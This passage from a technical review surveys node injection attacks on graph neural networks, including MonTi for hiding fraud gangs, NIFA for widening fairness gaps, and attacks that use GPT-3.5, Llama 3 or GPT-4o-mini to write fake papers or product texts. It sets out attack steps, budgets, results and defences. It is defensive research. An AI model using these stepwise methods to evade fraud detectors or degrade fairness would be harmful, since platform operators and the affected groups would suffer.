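Another provable defence, *AuditVotes* (2025), uses the inductive setting to avoid the memorisation flaw of the KDD Cup competition.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

Certified budgets in the main comparisons of 2023 were ten injected nodes with five links each. They grew to 140 nodes with six links each in 2024 and about 200 nodes with unlimited links in 2025. These figures come from different methods and partly from different graphs. The 2025 figure is the least impressive, since an MLP can tolerate any number of injected nodes.

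The table compares the budgets of real attacks with the largest number of injected nodes that single-node bi-smoothing could certify against at $p_e = p_n = 0.9$. These limits follow from the formula and assume a unanimous vote, so most predictions would have lower limits.

| Attack | Injected nodes | Links per node | Certifiable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NIA, one target | 1 | 1 | 692 nodes |
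| Chen and colleagues, Cora | 60 | 20 | 37 nodes |
| KDD Cup 2020 | 500 | 100 | 10 nodes |

Certificates therefore easily cover attacks with a single injected node, but not the large attacks common in competitions and benchmarks. The limit also doesn't grow with the graph. With six links per injected node, it is 118 nodes, which is about 4% of Cora-ML but only 0.02% of the competition graph.

Computing time is another obstacle on large graphs. Bi-smoothing runs the GNN 100,000 times to certify against evasion and trains 1,000 models to certify against poisoning. The collective certificate needs the same votes, but its linear programme adds little time. On one of the small citation graphs, the programme took less than three minutes for more than 1,500 test nodes and 140 injected ones. Dividing the graph takes less time because the number of models to train or run equals the number of parts.

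## Attacks on fraud detectors and on fairness, 2024 to 2025

Most injection attacks are designed to cause as many errors as possible or to change the prediction for one chosen node. MonTi instead helps a group of fraudsters get past a fraud detector, and NIFA makes a model's predictions differ more between demographic groups. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss either attack.

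### MonTi: hiding a whole gang

Choi, Kim and Whang introduced MonTi, a node injection attack, in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*. A fraud gang already has fraudulent nodes in the graph, such as fake reviews, and injects more nodes so that the detector classifies the existing ones as benign. The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels, and trains a surrogate model instead of querying the detector.

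For a gang $T$, MonTi minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\bigl(s_{t,\text{fraud}} - s_{t,\text{benign}},\,0\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the surrogate's score for each class. A gang member adds nothing to the loss once its benign score is the higher one, so the attack concentrates on members that the surrogate still catches. It also gains nothing from errors on honest nodes.

The attack works as follows:

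1. Collect the nodes within two links of the gang as candidate neighbours. If there are more than 128, a small network scores them and keeps the best 128. The score depends on the candidate's features, its number of links, how many gang members it links to, and the surrogate's representations of the candidate and the gang.
2. Feed the gang, the candidates and the injected nodes into a transformer, a neural network in which each node's representation can draw on all the others. The injected nodes start as random numbers.
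3. Calculate the injected nodes' features from their final representations, keeping them within the range of the real features.
4. Score each possible link by the cosine similarity between the final representations of the two nodes. An injected node can link to gang members, candidates or other injected nodes.
5. Give each injected node one link to a gang member, then assign the remaining links to the highest scores overall.

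The features and links come from the same representations, so training can adjust them to suit each other. G-NIA and G²A2C instead choose the features first.

The last step can divide the links very unevenly. With four injected nodes and 20 links, each node gets one link, and the other 16 could all go to the same node. An attack that adds nodes one at a time has to fix each node's links before choosing those of later nodes, so it usually gives every node the same number. Dividing the links unevenly lets some injected nodes concentrate on a few neighbours while others reach the whole gang.

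### The gangs and their budgets

Choi and colleagues tested MonTi on gangs in three graphs:

- **GossipCop-S** contains news articles, linked if several Twitter users shared both. A gang is a set of fake articles that the same user shared.
- **YelpChi** contains reviews, linked if they have the same author, or the same product and either the same star rating or the same month. A gang is a set of fake reviews by one user, or of one product in one month.
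- **LifeIns** contains claims from an anonymous insurance company, whose experts defined the links and guided the grouping into gangs.

| Average per gang | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent nodes (test gangs) | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Injected nodes | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Injected links | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

The number of injected nodes grows with the size of the gang and its immediate neighbourhood, up to a limit. These budgets are generous, allowing several injected nodes for each fraudulent one. An injected node can link to each gang member only once, so most of the links on YelpChi have to go to candidates or other injected nodes.

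### How many fraudsters got through

The table shows the share of gang members that three specialised fraud detectors misclassified when the attacker used a GCN as the surrogate. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN favour neighbours that are similar to the node. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels and treats injected nodes as unlabelled.

| Dataset | Detector | No attack | TDGIA | G-NIA | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
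| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 88.4% |
| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.6% | 60.7% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.7% | 24.6% | 25.8% | 41.3% |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 30.1% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.1% | 58.3% | 63.6% | 94.2% |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.0% | 28.2% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.2% | 18.3% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
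| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.7% | 23.4% | 17.1% | 27.3% |

MonTi beat TDGIA and G-NIA in every comparison, but it did little damage to two of the detectors on the insurance dataset, LifeIns. G²A2C did slightly better than MonTi against PC-GNN on that dataset, raising the error rate to 20.1%. An ordinary GCN was much easier to fool, and its error rate on LifeIns rose from 27.7% to 99.5%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the attacks were less effective on LifeIns partly because its features are discrete.

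A surrogate can be a poor fraud detector and still produce an effective attack. On YelpChi, the GCN surrogate missed 87% of the gang members even without an attack. Yet the attack built on it raised PC-GNN's error rate to 94.2%, compared with 69.9% for an attack built on another copy of PC-GNN.

MonTi also works against single targets. With one injected node and one link, it raised a GCN's error rate to 96.4% on a sample of ogbn-products and 85.3% on Pubmed. The best earlier attacks in the same test reached 94.9% and 82.0%.

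### Large gangs and copied features

Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are especially dangerous. On GossipCop-S, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's error rate from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs with at most ten nodes in their neighbourhood, including the gang itself, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with more than 1,000. But the budget formula allowed the smallest gangs to inject only one node each and the largest to inject at least 50, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a gang's size from that of its budget.

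Choi and colleagues also changed or removed parts of MonTi to see how much each contributed. These are the error rates on GossipCop-S from the full version of the paper:

| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.0% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| Full MonTi | 88.8% | 89.9% | 43.7% |
| Equal number of links per node | 87.3% | 88.7% | 42.2% |
| No candidate neighbours | 88.2% | 89.0% | 40.7% |
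| Random links | 79.6% | 81.4% | 39.3% |
| Features copied from random real nodes | 78.2% | 77.8% | 25.7% |

Sharing the links unevenly added less than two percentage points. Copied features were enough to do most of the damage against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, probably because most real articles are genuine and their features make the gang look genuine too. An attacker could copy a real article without working out how to produce optimised features. However, copied features achieved little against GAGA.

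### Would the attack work on a real platform?

The fraudulent nodes come from real data, but some of the gangs may not be real. In GossipCop-S, two fake articles count as a "gang" if even one person believes and shares both. Similarly, two unconnected people could be grouped as a gang for posting fake reviews of the same product in the same month. LifeIns has the most convincing gangs because insurance experts helped define them, but the company did not allow the researchers to publish further details.

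The links are less realistic. A YelpChi attacker can't choose them individually, because they follow from a review's author, product, rating and date. A new five-star review would link to every other five-star review of that product, not just the ones MonTi selects. In GossipCop-S, the attacker would need several users to share both the injected article and each article it should link to.

An operator would be unlikely to notice the attack from overall accuracy. On GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN misclassified 18.7% of nodes outside the targeted gang both before and after the attack. The injected nodes might still stand out, but Choi and colleagues did not test anomaly detectors. They suggest training detectors on simulated attacks and looking for suspicious groups around a node instead of judging each neighbour separately.

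Two papers from 2026 support adversarial training as a defense, though neither tested MonTi. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) added up to 1,000 nodes to a graph of network traffic. The detector missed more attacks only when the number of added nodes exceeded 100, and training on mild attacks made it more robust to severe ones. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) studied money launderers who redirect existing payments to other accounts. This attack edits edges rather than injecting nodes, but adversarial training consistently helped against it too.

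### NIFA: widening the gap between groups

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, present NIFA, an attack that injects nodes to make a model less fair. It is designed to make predictions depend more on a sensitive attribute, such as gender, while keeping accuracy high. NIFA is a poisoning attack, and the attacker knows the graph, the labels and each person's group, but not the victim's model.

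Luo and colleagues measure unfairness in two ways. Let $s$ be a person's group (0 or 1), $y$ the correct class and $\hat y$ the predicted one. The two gaps, averaged over all classes $c$, are

$$\Delta_{SP} = \operatorname*{avg}_c\,\bigl|P(\hat y=c\mid s=0)-P(\hat y=c\mid s=1)\bigr|,$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = \operatorname*{avg}_c\,\bigl|P(\hat y=c\mid y=c,\,s=0)-P(\hat y=c\mid y=c,\,s=1)\bigr|.$$

The first, statistical parity, compares how often the model predicts each class for the two groups. If it predicts that 30% of one group and 20% of the other work in education, the gap for that class is ten percentage points. The second, equal opportunity, compares how often the model correctly identifies each group's members of a class. If the groups have different jobs, a perfectly accurate model has a statistical parity gap but no equal opportunity gap.

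### Uncertain targets and separate groups

NIFA chooses its links by two principles. The first is to target nodes whose predictions are uncertain, since those predictions should be easier to change. The attacker trains a GCN, runs it 20 times with some of its parameters randomly switched off each time, and treats the nodes whose predictions vary most as the most uncertain. In the main experiments, NIFA chose its targets from the most uncertain half of each group, so this filter is not very selective.

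The second principle is to link each injected node to members of only one group, with half of the injected nodes assigned to each group. The nodes then spread information within the groups but not between them. Luo and colleagues prove that this raises the share of a target's neighbours that belong to its own group. For example, if six of a person's ten neighbours are from the same group as that person, two injected nodes raise the share from 60% to 67%. But the proof counts an injected node as a member of the group it links to, and whether the node makes the predictions less fair depends on its features.

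NIFA chooses those features by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{CF} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{SP}+\mathcal{L}_{EO}).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the surrogate accurate. The term $\mathcal{L}_{CF}$ rewards a large difference between the average features of the two sets of injected nodes, and the last two terms reward differences between the model's outputs for the two groups. The attack alternates between training the surrogate and adjusting the injected nodes' features. Because the loss rewards a gap in either direction, the attacker doesn't choose which group ends up worse off.

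### How much less fair the models became

Pokec-z and Pokec-n are samples of a Slovak social network, and the model predicts what field a user works in. DBLP is a network of researchers who have written papers together, and the model predicts their research area. NIFA injected 102 nodes into Pokec-z, 87 into Pokec-n and 32 into DBLP, in each case equal to 1% of the labelled nodes but less than 0.2% of all nodes. The table shows the results for a GCN before and after the attack.

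| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy | $\Delta_{SP}$ | $\Delta_{EO}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | region | 71.2% to 70.5% | 7.1 to 17.4 points | 5.1 to 15.6 points |
| Pokec-n | region | 70.9% to 70.1% | 0.9 to 10.1 points | 2.4 to 9.9 points |
| DBLP | gender | 95.9% to 93.4% | 3.8 to 13.5 points | 1.9 to 20.3 points |

The drop in accuracy would be easy to miss on the Pokec graphs but is more noticeable on DBLP, where the error rate rose from 4.1% to 6.6%.

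NIFA also worked against models designed to be fair, such as FairSIN, whose statistical parity gap on Pokec-n rose from 0.4 to 11.8 points. On the same graph, the gap for GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, rose only from 1.7 to 3.3 points.

Attacks on accuracy don't reliably widen the statistical parity gap. With the same number of injected nodes, TDGIA lowered the GCN's accuracy on Pokec-z to 62.2% but reduced the gap to 1.7 points. The earlier attack in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds links between existing nodes. In Luo and colleagues' test, it left a gap of 6.6 points, slightly below the 7.1 points without an attack.

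When NIFA targeted the nodes with the fewest links instead of uncertain nodes, the statistical parity gap was larger on Pokec-n, at 12.4 points, but much smaller on DBLP, at 6.3 points.

### Realism and later tests

NIFA's links are plausible on Pokec, where users can follow others without their consent. They are less plausible on DBLP, where a fake researcher would need joint papers with 24 real researchers. The injected nodes may also be conspicuous because they have more links than the average node. Luo and colleagues gave each one 50 links on the Pokec graphs and 24 on DBLP, and describe these as the averages in the original graphs. But their own counts of nodes and links give averages of about 18 and 16 on the two Pokec graphs and 6 on DBLP.

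An attacker can enter a false age or false hobbies on a social network, but NIFA checks only that each feature stays within its real range, not that the whole profile makes sense. The attacker also has to know people's regions or genders.

Figge, Gunneweg and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Fairness*, repeated the NIFA experiments and confirmed that the attack makes standard GNNs less fair while preserving accuracy. They could only partly confirm that NIFA beats other attacks, because they had trouble reproducing those attacks. They also extended NIFA to sensitive attributes with more than two groups. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that few graphs are available for evaluating group fairness and that studies frequently use the two Pokec graphs.

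### Detecting and preventing unfairness

Existing defences protected accuracy better than fairness. With GNNGuard, accuracy on Pokec-z returned to 71.5%, but the statistical parity gap was 18.1 points, slightly larger than without the defence. Luo and colleagues also tried leaving the most uncertain nodes out of the training labels, which reduced the gap, but not to its original level.

An operator who measured fairness would probably notice NIFA. On Pokec-z, it raised the statistical parity gap by ten points, while the gap normally varied by about one point between training runs. But the operator would need to know which group each person belongs to, and the two fairness measures can miss other harms. *FairGSE* (2025) found that some models designed to be fair score well on both measures but produce extremely high false positive rates on credit data.

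Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, give a guaranteed bound on how unfair a model can become under limited changes to features and links. In the 2023 version of the paper, the bound held for relatively small changes. It does not cover injected nodes, so a proven defence against NIFA would need to extend it to nodes whose features and links the attacker chooses.

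## Injected nodes that must carry readable text, 2024 to 2026

Most injection attacks produce a vector of numbers for each new node, but an attacker usually can't submit a vector directly. A fake paper, for example, needs a title and an abstract, which the model's owner converts into numbers with a program called an encoder. Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv are text-attributed graphs, meaning that their nodes carry text, although most attack papers use only the vectors.

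Node injection is considered realistic because anyone can post a paper, but the attacker must be able to write that paper, and the most damaging vector may match no text or only nonsense. The attacker also may not know which encoder the graph's owner uses. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intruding with Words* that a mismatch could give the attack away. Encoders that record words produce vectors that are mostly zeros, while language models produce vectors with hardly any, so a vector designed for one kind would stand out among vectors from the other.

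Lei and colleagues tried three ways of producing the text and tested them with two encoders, bag-of-words and GTR. Bag-of-words records which of 500 frequent words a text contains, leaving out very common ones such as "the". GTR is a language model that turns a whole text into a vector of length 1. The attacks took place after training and added 60 nodes to Cora, 90 to Citeseer and 400 to Pubmed. These budgets were large, with over a fifth as many new links as existing ones. They placed the links with five existing methods, including TDGIA's.

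### ITGIA: turning a vector back into text

The first attack, ITGIA, starts from a harmful vector and looks for a text that matches it:

1. Optimise each injected node's vector by gradient, rescaling it to length 1 after every step because GTR produces only vectors of that length.
2. Pass the result to Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs a text from its vector and corrects its guess over 20 rounds.

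Vec2Text can recover about two thirds of short texts from their vectors, but the vectors ITGIA gives it mostly don't come from real text. On Cora, the cosine similarity between the vector the attacker wanted and the vector of the resulting text was only 0.14. Adding HAO, which rewards similarity to a node's neighbours, raised it to 0.67, probably because the neighbours' vectors do come from real text.

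The table shows a GCN's accuracy with GTR as the encoder. Each figure is the lowest across the five ways of placing links. The last column is for VTGIA, the second attack.

| Dataset | No attack | Vectors without text | ITGIA | ITGIA with HAO | VTGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 31.1% | 71.4% | 65.7% | 80.8% |
| Citeseer | 75.9% | 21.5% | 66.2% | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Pubmed | 87.9% | 38.3% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 75.4% |

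The attack loses much of its effect when the injected nodes' vectors are converted to text, and the resulting text is unreadable. One sample from the attack on Cora resembles liner notes for a fictional album. A sample produced with HAO contains the phrase "Proplective information with no associativity at all".

Lei and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the next word poorly. The real papers in Cora had an average perplexity of 110, compared with 624 for ITGIA's texts and 547 for ITGIA's texts with HAO.

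### VTGIA: asking for a misleading paper

For VTGIA, Lei and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the fake papers and chose the links afterwards. They tried asking for three kinds of paper: one unlike its neighbours, one on an unrelated subject, and one that belongs to every class at once. One of the unrelated papers was about martial arts in Japanese history.

These papers read well but did the least damage, as the table shows. The prompt includes no information about the GNN's weaknesses, so the language model cannot tailor the text to exploit them.

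The injected abstracts on Cora had an average perplexity between 14 and 21, far below that of the real papers. Lei and colleagues treat this as a success, but a defender could also flag abstracts that are much more predictable than real ones.

### WTGIA: choosing the words first

The third attack, WTGIA, uses bag-of-words, where each number in the vector has a plain meaning: a word is either present or absent. It has four steps:

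1. Start each injected node with no words, then switch on those with the strongest gradients until reaching a limit. This is normally the average for a real paper, or about 30 of the 500 words on Cora.
2. Ask a language model for a title and abstract that contain these words and stay within a length limit.
3. Block the remaining vocabulary words while the model writes. Lei and colleagues did this with the open model Llama 3 but not with GPT-3.5.
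4. Check which required words are missing and ask for a correction. After several rounds, keep the version that uses the most required words.

The encoder ignores every word outside its vocabulary. This makes the text easier to write, because the language model can use those words to connect the required ones without changing the vector.

The next table gives a GCN's accuracy with bag-of-words, averaged over the five ways of placing links.

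| Dataset | No attack | Chosen words without text | Text by Llama 3 | Text by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.5% | 46.5% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| Citeseer | 75.9% | 48.8% | 49.0% | 52.3% |
| Pubmed | 86.4% | 45.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% |

Using Llama 3 to write real text weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. Its texts on Cora had a perplexity of 90, close to that of real papers, but a human reader might still notice problems. One abstract shifted from neural networks to power grids and contained a placeholder where the size of the improvement should have been.

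Lei and colleagues also examined AFGSM's rule against pairs of words that never occur together in a real paper. In Cora, 97% of word pairs in the vocabulary occur together in at least one paper, and in Pubmed almost every pair does. The rule therefore excludes very few pairs and can't ensure that a list of words makes sense.

### When more words stop helping

A longer word list gives the attacker a more harmful vector but is harder to turn into an abstract. The table shows this for Cora, with GPT-3.5 writing the abstracts.

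| Required words | Accuracy, words without text | Accuracy, with text | Required words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 30 | 46.5% | 47.7% | 84% |
| 50 | 40.3% | 43.3% | 81% |
| 75 | 37.2% | 44.5% | 66% |
| 100 | 36.7% | 47.1% | 53% |

When the text had to include 100 specified words, it left out almost half of them and did about as much damage as text with 30 required words. The length limit, about 300 words on Cora, partly explains the omissions, since an attacker with unlimited space could include every word on any list. On Pubmed, GPT-3.5 failed to produce meaningful text from lists of 75 or more words when it also had to stay on topic.

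These results are from 2024. Newer language models are probably better at fitting long lists of words into readable text, so the best list length may have risen.

The limit on words matters most against a homophily defender. Suppose that the target uses $k$ vocabulary words, the injected node uses $m$, and the defender keeps links with a cosine similarity of at least $c$. For word lists, the similarity is the number of shared words divided by $\sqrt{mk}$. The injected node therefore needs $c\sqrt{mk}$ words in common with the target, which leaves at most

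$$b = \left\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \right\rfloor$$

words to take from other classes. If both nodes use 30 words and the threshold is 0.1, three shared words are enough and the other 27 can be harmful.

EGuard with this threshold did much better on Cora than the formula suggests. Its accuracy was 84.6% without an attack and between 79% and 82% under WTGIA. The formula covers a single target, but an injected node with 20 links has to share enough words with each of its neighbours. Lists of 100 words lowered EGuard's accuracy to as little as 64.6%, but only when injected as vectors rather than text, and GPT-3.5 could fit only about half of such a list into an abstract.

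The defence was less reliable on Pubmed, where WTGIA's texts reduced EGuard's accuracy from 86.5% to between 62% and 66%. When the attack used only the chosen words, without turning them into text, accuracy stayed above 80%. Lei and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the language model added common medical words that made the fake papers resemble their neighbours.

Layer normalisation also helped less, because real text doesn't produce the abnormally large vectors that it shrinks. On Citeseer, a GCN with layer normalisation was 52–58% accurate under WTGIA, compared with 48–51% for a plain GCN. On Cora it still helped considerably, raising accuracy from 35–52% to 66–74%.

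### Changing the encoder

WTGIA's best results depend on the defender using bag-of-words. Lei and colleagues gave the same texts, written by Llama 3, to a GCN that used GTR instead:

| Dataset | Bag-of-words, no attack | Bag-of-words, WTGIA | GTR, no attack | GTR, WTGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.5% | 47.1% | 87.2% | 79.2% |
| Citeseer | 75.9% | 49.0% | 75.9% | 68.7% |
| Pubmed | 86.4% | 45.6% | 87.9% | 66.9% |

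On ogbn-arxiv, the strongest version lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 54.0% with bag-of-words, slightly below an MLP's accuracy. With GTR, it lowered accuracy only from 72.4% to 65.1%.

The likely reason is that WTGIA picks words by the weight a bag-of-words model gives them, while GTR encodes the whole abstract, including the connecting words that bag-of-words ignored. The vector for an abstract about neural networks therefore still reflects that topic, whichever 30 words the abstract had to include.

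Most of the strange words ITGIA produces are missing from the bag-of-words vocabulary, so the injected vectors are nearly all zeros, and accuracy on Cora stayed at about 85% or higher. The attack also transferred poorly between language models. When Lei and colleagues replaced GTR with Sentence-BERT, accuracy under one version of the attack was 85.1% instead of 65.7%.

Switching encoders as a defence hardly changes accuracy when there is no attack. However, it relies on the attacker guessing the wrong encoder, and only a few are in wide use. An attacker could also design one text to work against several encoders, which Lei and colleagues did not try.

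### Using a language model as the classifier

A defender can also replace the GNN with a language model that classifies each paper from its text, with or without the texts of some neighbours. The table shows this method's accuracy when the language model received no labelled examples.

| Dataset | With neighbours, no attack | With neighbours, WTGIA | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.6% | 74.8% | 67.9% |
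| Citeseer | 69.2% | 67.7% | 59.5% |
| Pubmed | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.8% |

WTGIA lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than four points. When the request included labelled examples, the largest drop was 6.8 points, on Cora. Like an MLP, a language model that doesn't see a node's neighbours is immune to injected nodes. On Pubmed, leaving out the neighbours didn't reduce accuracy in the test without examples, and the classifier was more accurate than the GCN. On Cora and Citeseer, leaving them out lowered accuracy by about ten points, more than the attack did.

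### An attacker with few labels, June 2025

WTGIA needs a surrogate model to choose its words. The attacker in *Navigating the Black Box* has labels for only 10% of the test nodes, so the paper's attack, ATAG-LLM, uses a surrogate only to estimate which nodes near the target matter most. For each injected node, it then does the following:

1. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a text in three ways. The first request is for something unlike the target's text. The second adds examples to imitate and to avoid. The third asks the model to blend the good examples and use their keywords. All three require a text that fits the dataset's topic and categories.
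2. Repeat this once, which gives six candidate texts.
3. Keep the text with the lowest similarity score and link the new node to the target.

The score for an injected node $w$ and a target $t$ is

$$s(t,w) = (1-\lambda)\cos(x_t,x_w) + \lambda\sum_i a_i\cos(x_i,x_w), \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

where $a_i$ is the estimated importance of node $i$ near the target. Nine tenths of the weight is on the target itself.

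The tests used two networks of Amazon products, one of history books and one of fitness items. The table gives the share of targets that changed class after the attacker injected five nodes with one link each. "Random text" is text that a language model wrote about the right topic with no other guidance.

| Dataset | Model | TDGIA, no text | WTGIA | Random text | ATAG-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
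| History books | GCN | 40.4% | 16.6% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| History books | EGuard | 16.7% | 14.4% | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| Fitness | GCN | 39.0% | 8.5% | 32.9% | 73.2% |
| Fitness | EGuard | 5.1% | 4.0% | 49.6% | 78.9% |

On the history books, the careful selection barely helped against a GCN. These books have long descriptions, so even a random text can be far from the target's. ATAG-LLM did far better than random text on the fitness products, which have only titles, averaging about 22 words.

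Unexpectedly, EGuard, the homophily defender, was easier to fool than the GCN. The experiments encoded text with BERT, an older language model that tends to give unrelated texts fairly similar vectors. EGuard may therefore have cut few links to nodes with real text, while still catching TDGIA's artificial vectors. The use of BERT may also explain WTGIA's poor results, since WTGIA chose its words for a different encoder.

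The attack was weaker when the injected nodes could link only to a neighbour of the target. With ten injected nodes, it changed 43.5% of the fitness targets but only 20.3% of the history books, the same share as random text changed.

Readable text makes the injected nodes realistic, but not their links. In both networks, a link means that customers often buy or view two products together. An attacker could write a fake product page but would need many real or simulated shoppers to create its links.

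### GraphTextack: evolving links and classes

In GraphTextack, Ma and colleagues at the University of Michigan present a poisoning attack meant to lower the overall accuracy of GNNs whose features come from a language model. They argue that a surrogate can't imitate these models well, so their attack queries the target model instead.

Like GANI, GraphTextack uses a genetic algorithm, with 30 candidates at a time and up to 50 generations. Each candidate is a set of links for a new node and a class from which to draw the node's features. The attack injects the best candidate, then starts again with the next node.

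Candidates compete on a fitness score,

$$\text{fitness} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{|N_2|}\sum_{v\in N_2}|C_v - C_v'| \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{PR},$$

where $N_2$ is the set of nodes within two links of the injected node. The first term is the average change in the model's confidence in its predictions for those nodes, from $C_v$ before the injection to $C_v'$ after it. The second is the injected node's PageRank, the share of time that a random walk along the links would spend there.

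The first term is a rough measure of damage because it ignores the direction of the change. Raising the model's confidence in a correct prediction from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as much as lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6. The score also measures the effect on the current model, but the damage occurs after retraining.

The budgets ranged from 1% to 5% of the nodes, and each injected node had a typical number of links for the graph. The table shows the accuracy of One-for-All, a model that combines language-model features with a GNN. The simple baseline places links at random, favouring well-connected nodes.

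| Dataset | No attack | GraphTextack, 1% | GraphTextack, 5% | WTGIA, 5% | Simple baseline, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95% | 73.99% | 62.02% | 65.80% | 72.39% |
| WikiCS | 76.31% | 71.69% | 61.35% | 60.95% | 69.95% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.44% | 71.95% | 66.61% | 67.61% | 69.27% |
| ogbn-products (part) | 83.51% | 78.99% | 69.05% | 71.83% | 75.29% |

GraphTextack clearly beat the simple baseline, but its lead over the best other attack was often small. On Cora at 5%, an edge-editing attack adapted to change only the injected nodes' links lowered accuracy to 62.59%, which differs from GraphTextack's result by no more than the variation between runs. Removing the confidence term weakened GraphTextack much more than removing PageRank. On WikiCS at 5%, accuracy was 61.4% under the full attack, 62.0% without PageRank, and 66.8% without the confidence term.

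The number of queries could be a problem for a real attacker. With 30 candidates and 50 generations, each injected node takes up to 1,500 evaluations, so injecting 135 nodes (5% of Cora) takes up to about 200,000. Each evaluation needs predictions for a whole neighbourhood.

GraphTextack also doesn't write any text. It samples each injected node's features from those of existing nodes in the chosen class. If this means copying one real paper's vector, the attacker could post that paper's abstract again, but a duplicate is easy to find. If it means mixing several vectors, the attacker again has no text to match the resulting vector.

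### Comparison with editing the target's text, 2026

In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare WTGIA with their own attack, BadGraph, which edits existing nodes. For each target, BadGraph uses a language model to remove one link, add one to a dissimilar node, and rewrite the target's text around a keyword from that node. Both attacks take place after training, and the attacker doesn't know the encoder. The table shows part of the results. TF-IDF is an encoder that counts words and gives rare ones more weight.

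| Dataset | Model | No attack | WTGIA | BadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN with Sentence-BERT | 87.1% | 86.3% | 56.0% |
| Cora | GraphSAGE with Sentence-BERT | 86.0% | 83.3% | 39.9% |
| ogbn-arxiv | GIN with TF-IDF | 63.1% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Cora | DeepSeek-V3 as classifier | 71.9% | 63.7% | 17.0% |
| Cora | Mistral 7B as classifier | 43.7% | 21.5% | 16.3% |

BadGraph did more damage in every row, but it has a large advantage because it can rewrite the target paper. It could make the paper appear to be about another subject, and a human reader might then agree with the model's new answer. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell to 25.6% when BadGraph changed only the text and to 67.0% when it changed only the links. A language model that classifies papers seems to rely mainly on each paper's own text, which an injection attacker can't change.

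This protection isn't dependable, since WTGIA halved the accuracy of the much smaller Mistral 7B.

WTGIA's effect on models with language-model features varies widely between studies. On Cora, it lowered average accuracy by eight points in Lei and colleagues' tests and by 15 points in GraphTextack's, but by less than one point for the GCN in the table. The GraphTextack figure comes from a poisoning attack, while the other two come from attacks on trained models, so the difference may have little to do with the text.

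In the broadest recent study of LLM-enhanced GNNs, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 combinations of text encoder and GNN against nine attacks. None of these attacks injects nodes, so the study does not show how well the models resist injection. They also warn that language models have probably seen Cora and Pubmed during training, possibly with the correct labels, so they included a network of computer science papers from 2023 onwards. Lei and colleagues tested language models as classifiers only on older datasets, and part of the apparent resistance to WTGIA could therefore come from labels the models had already seen.
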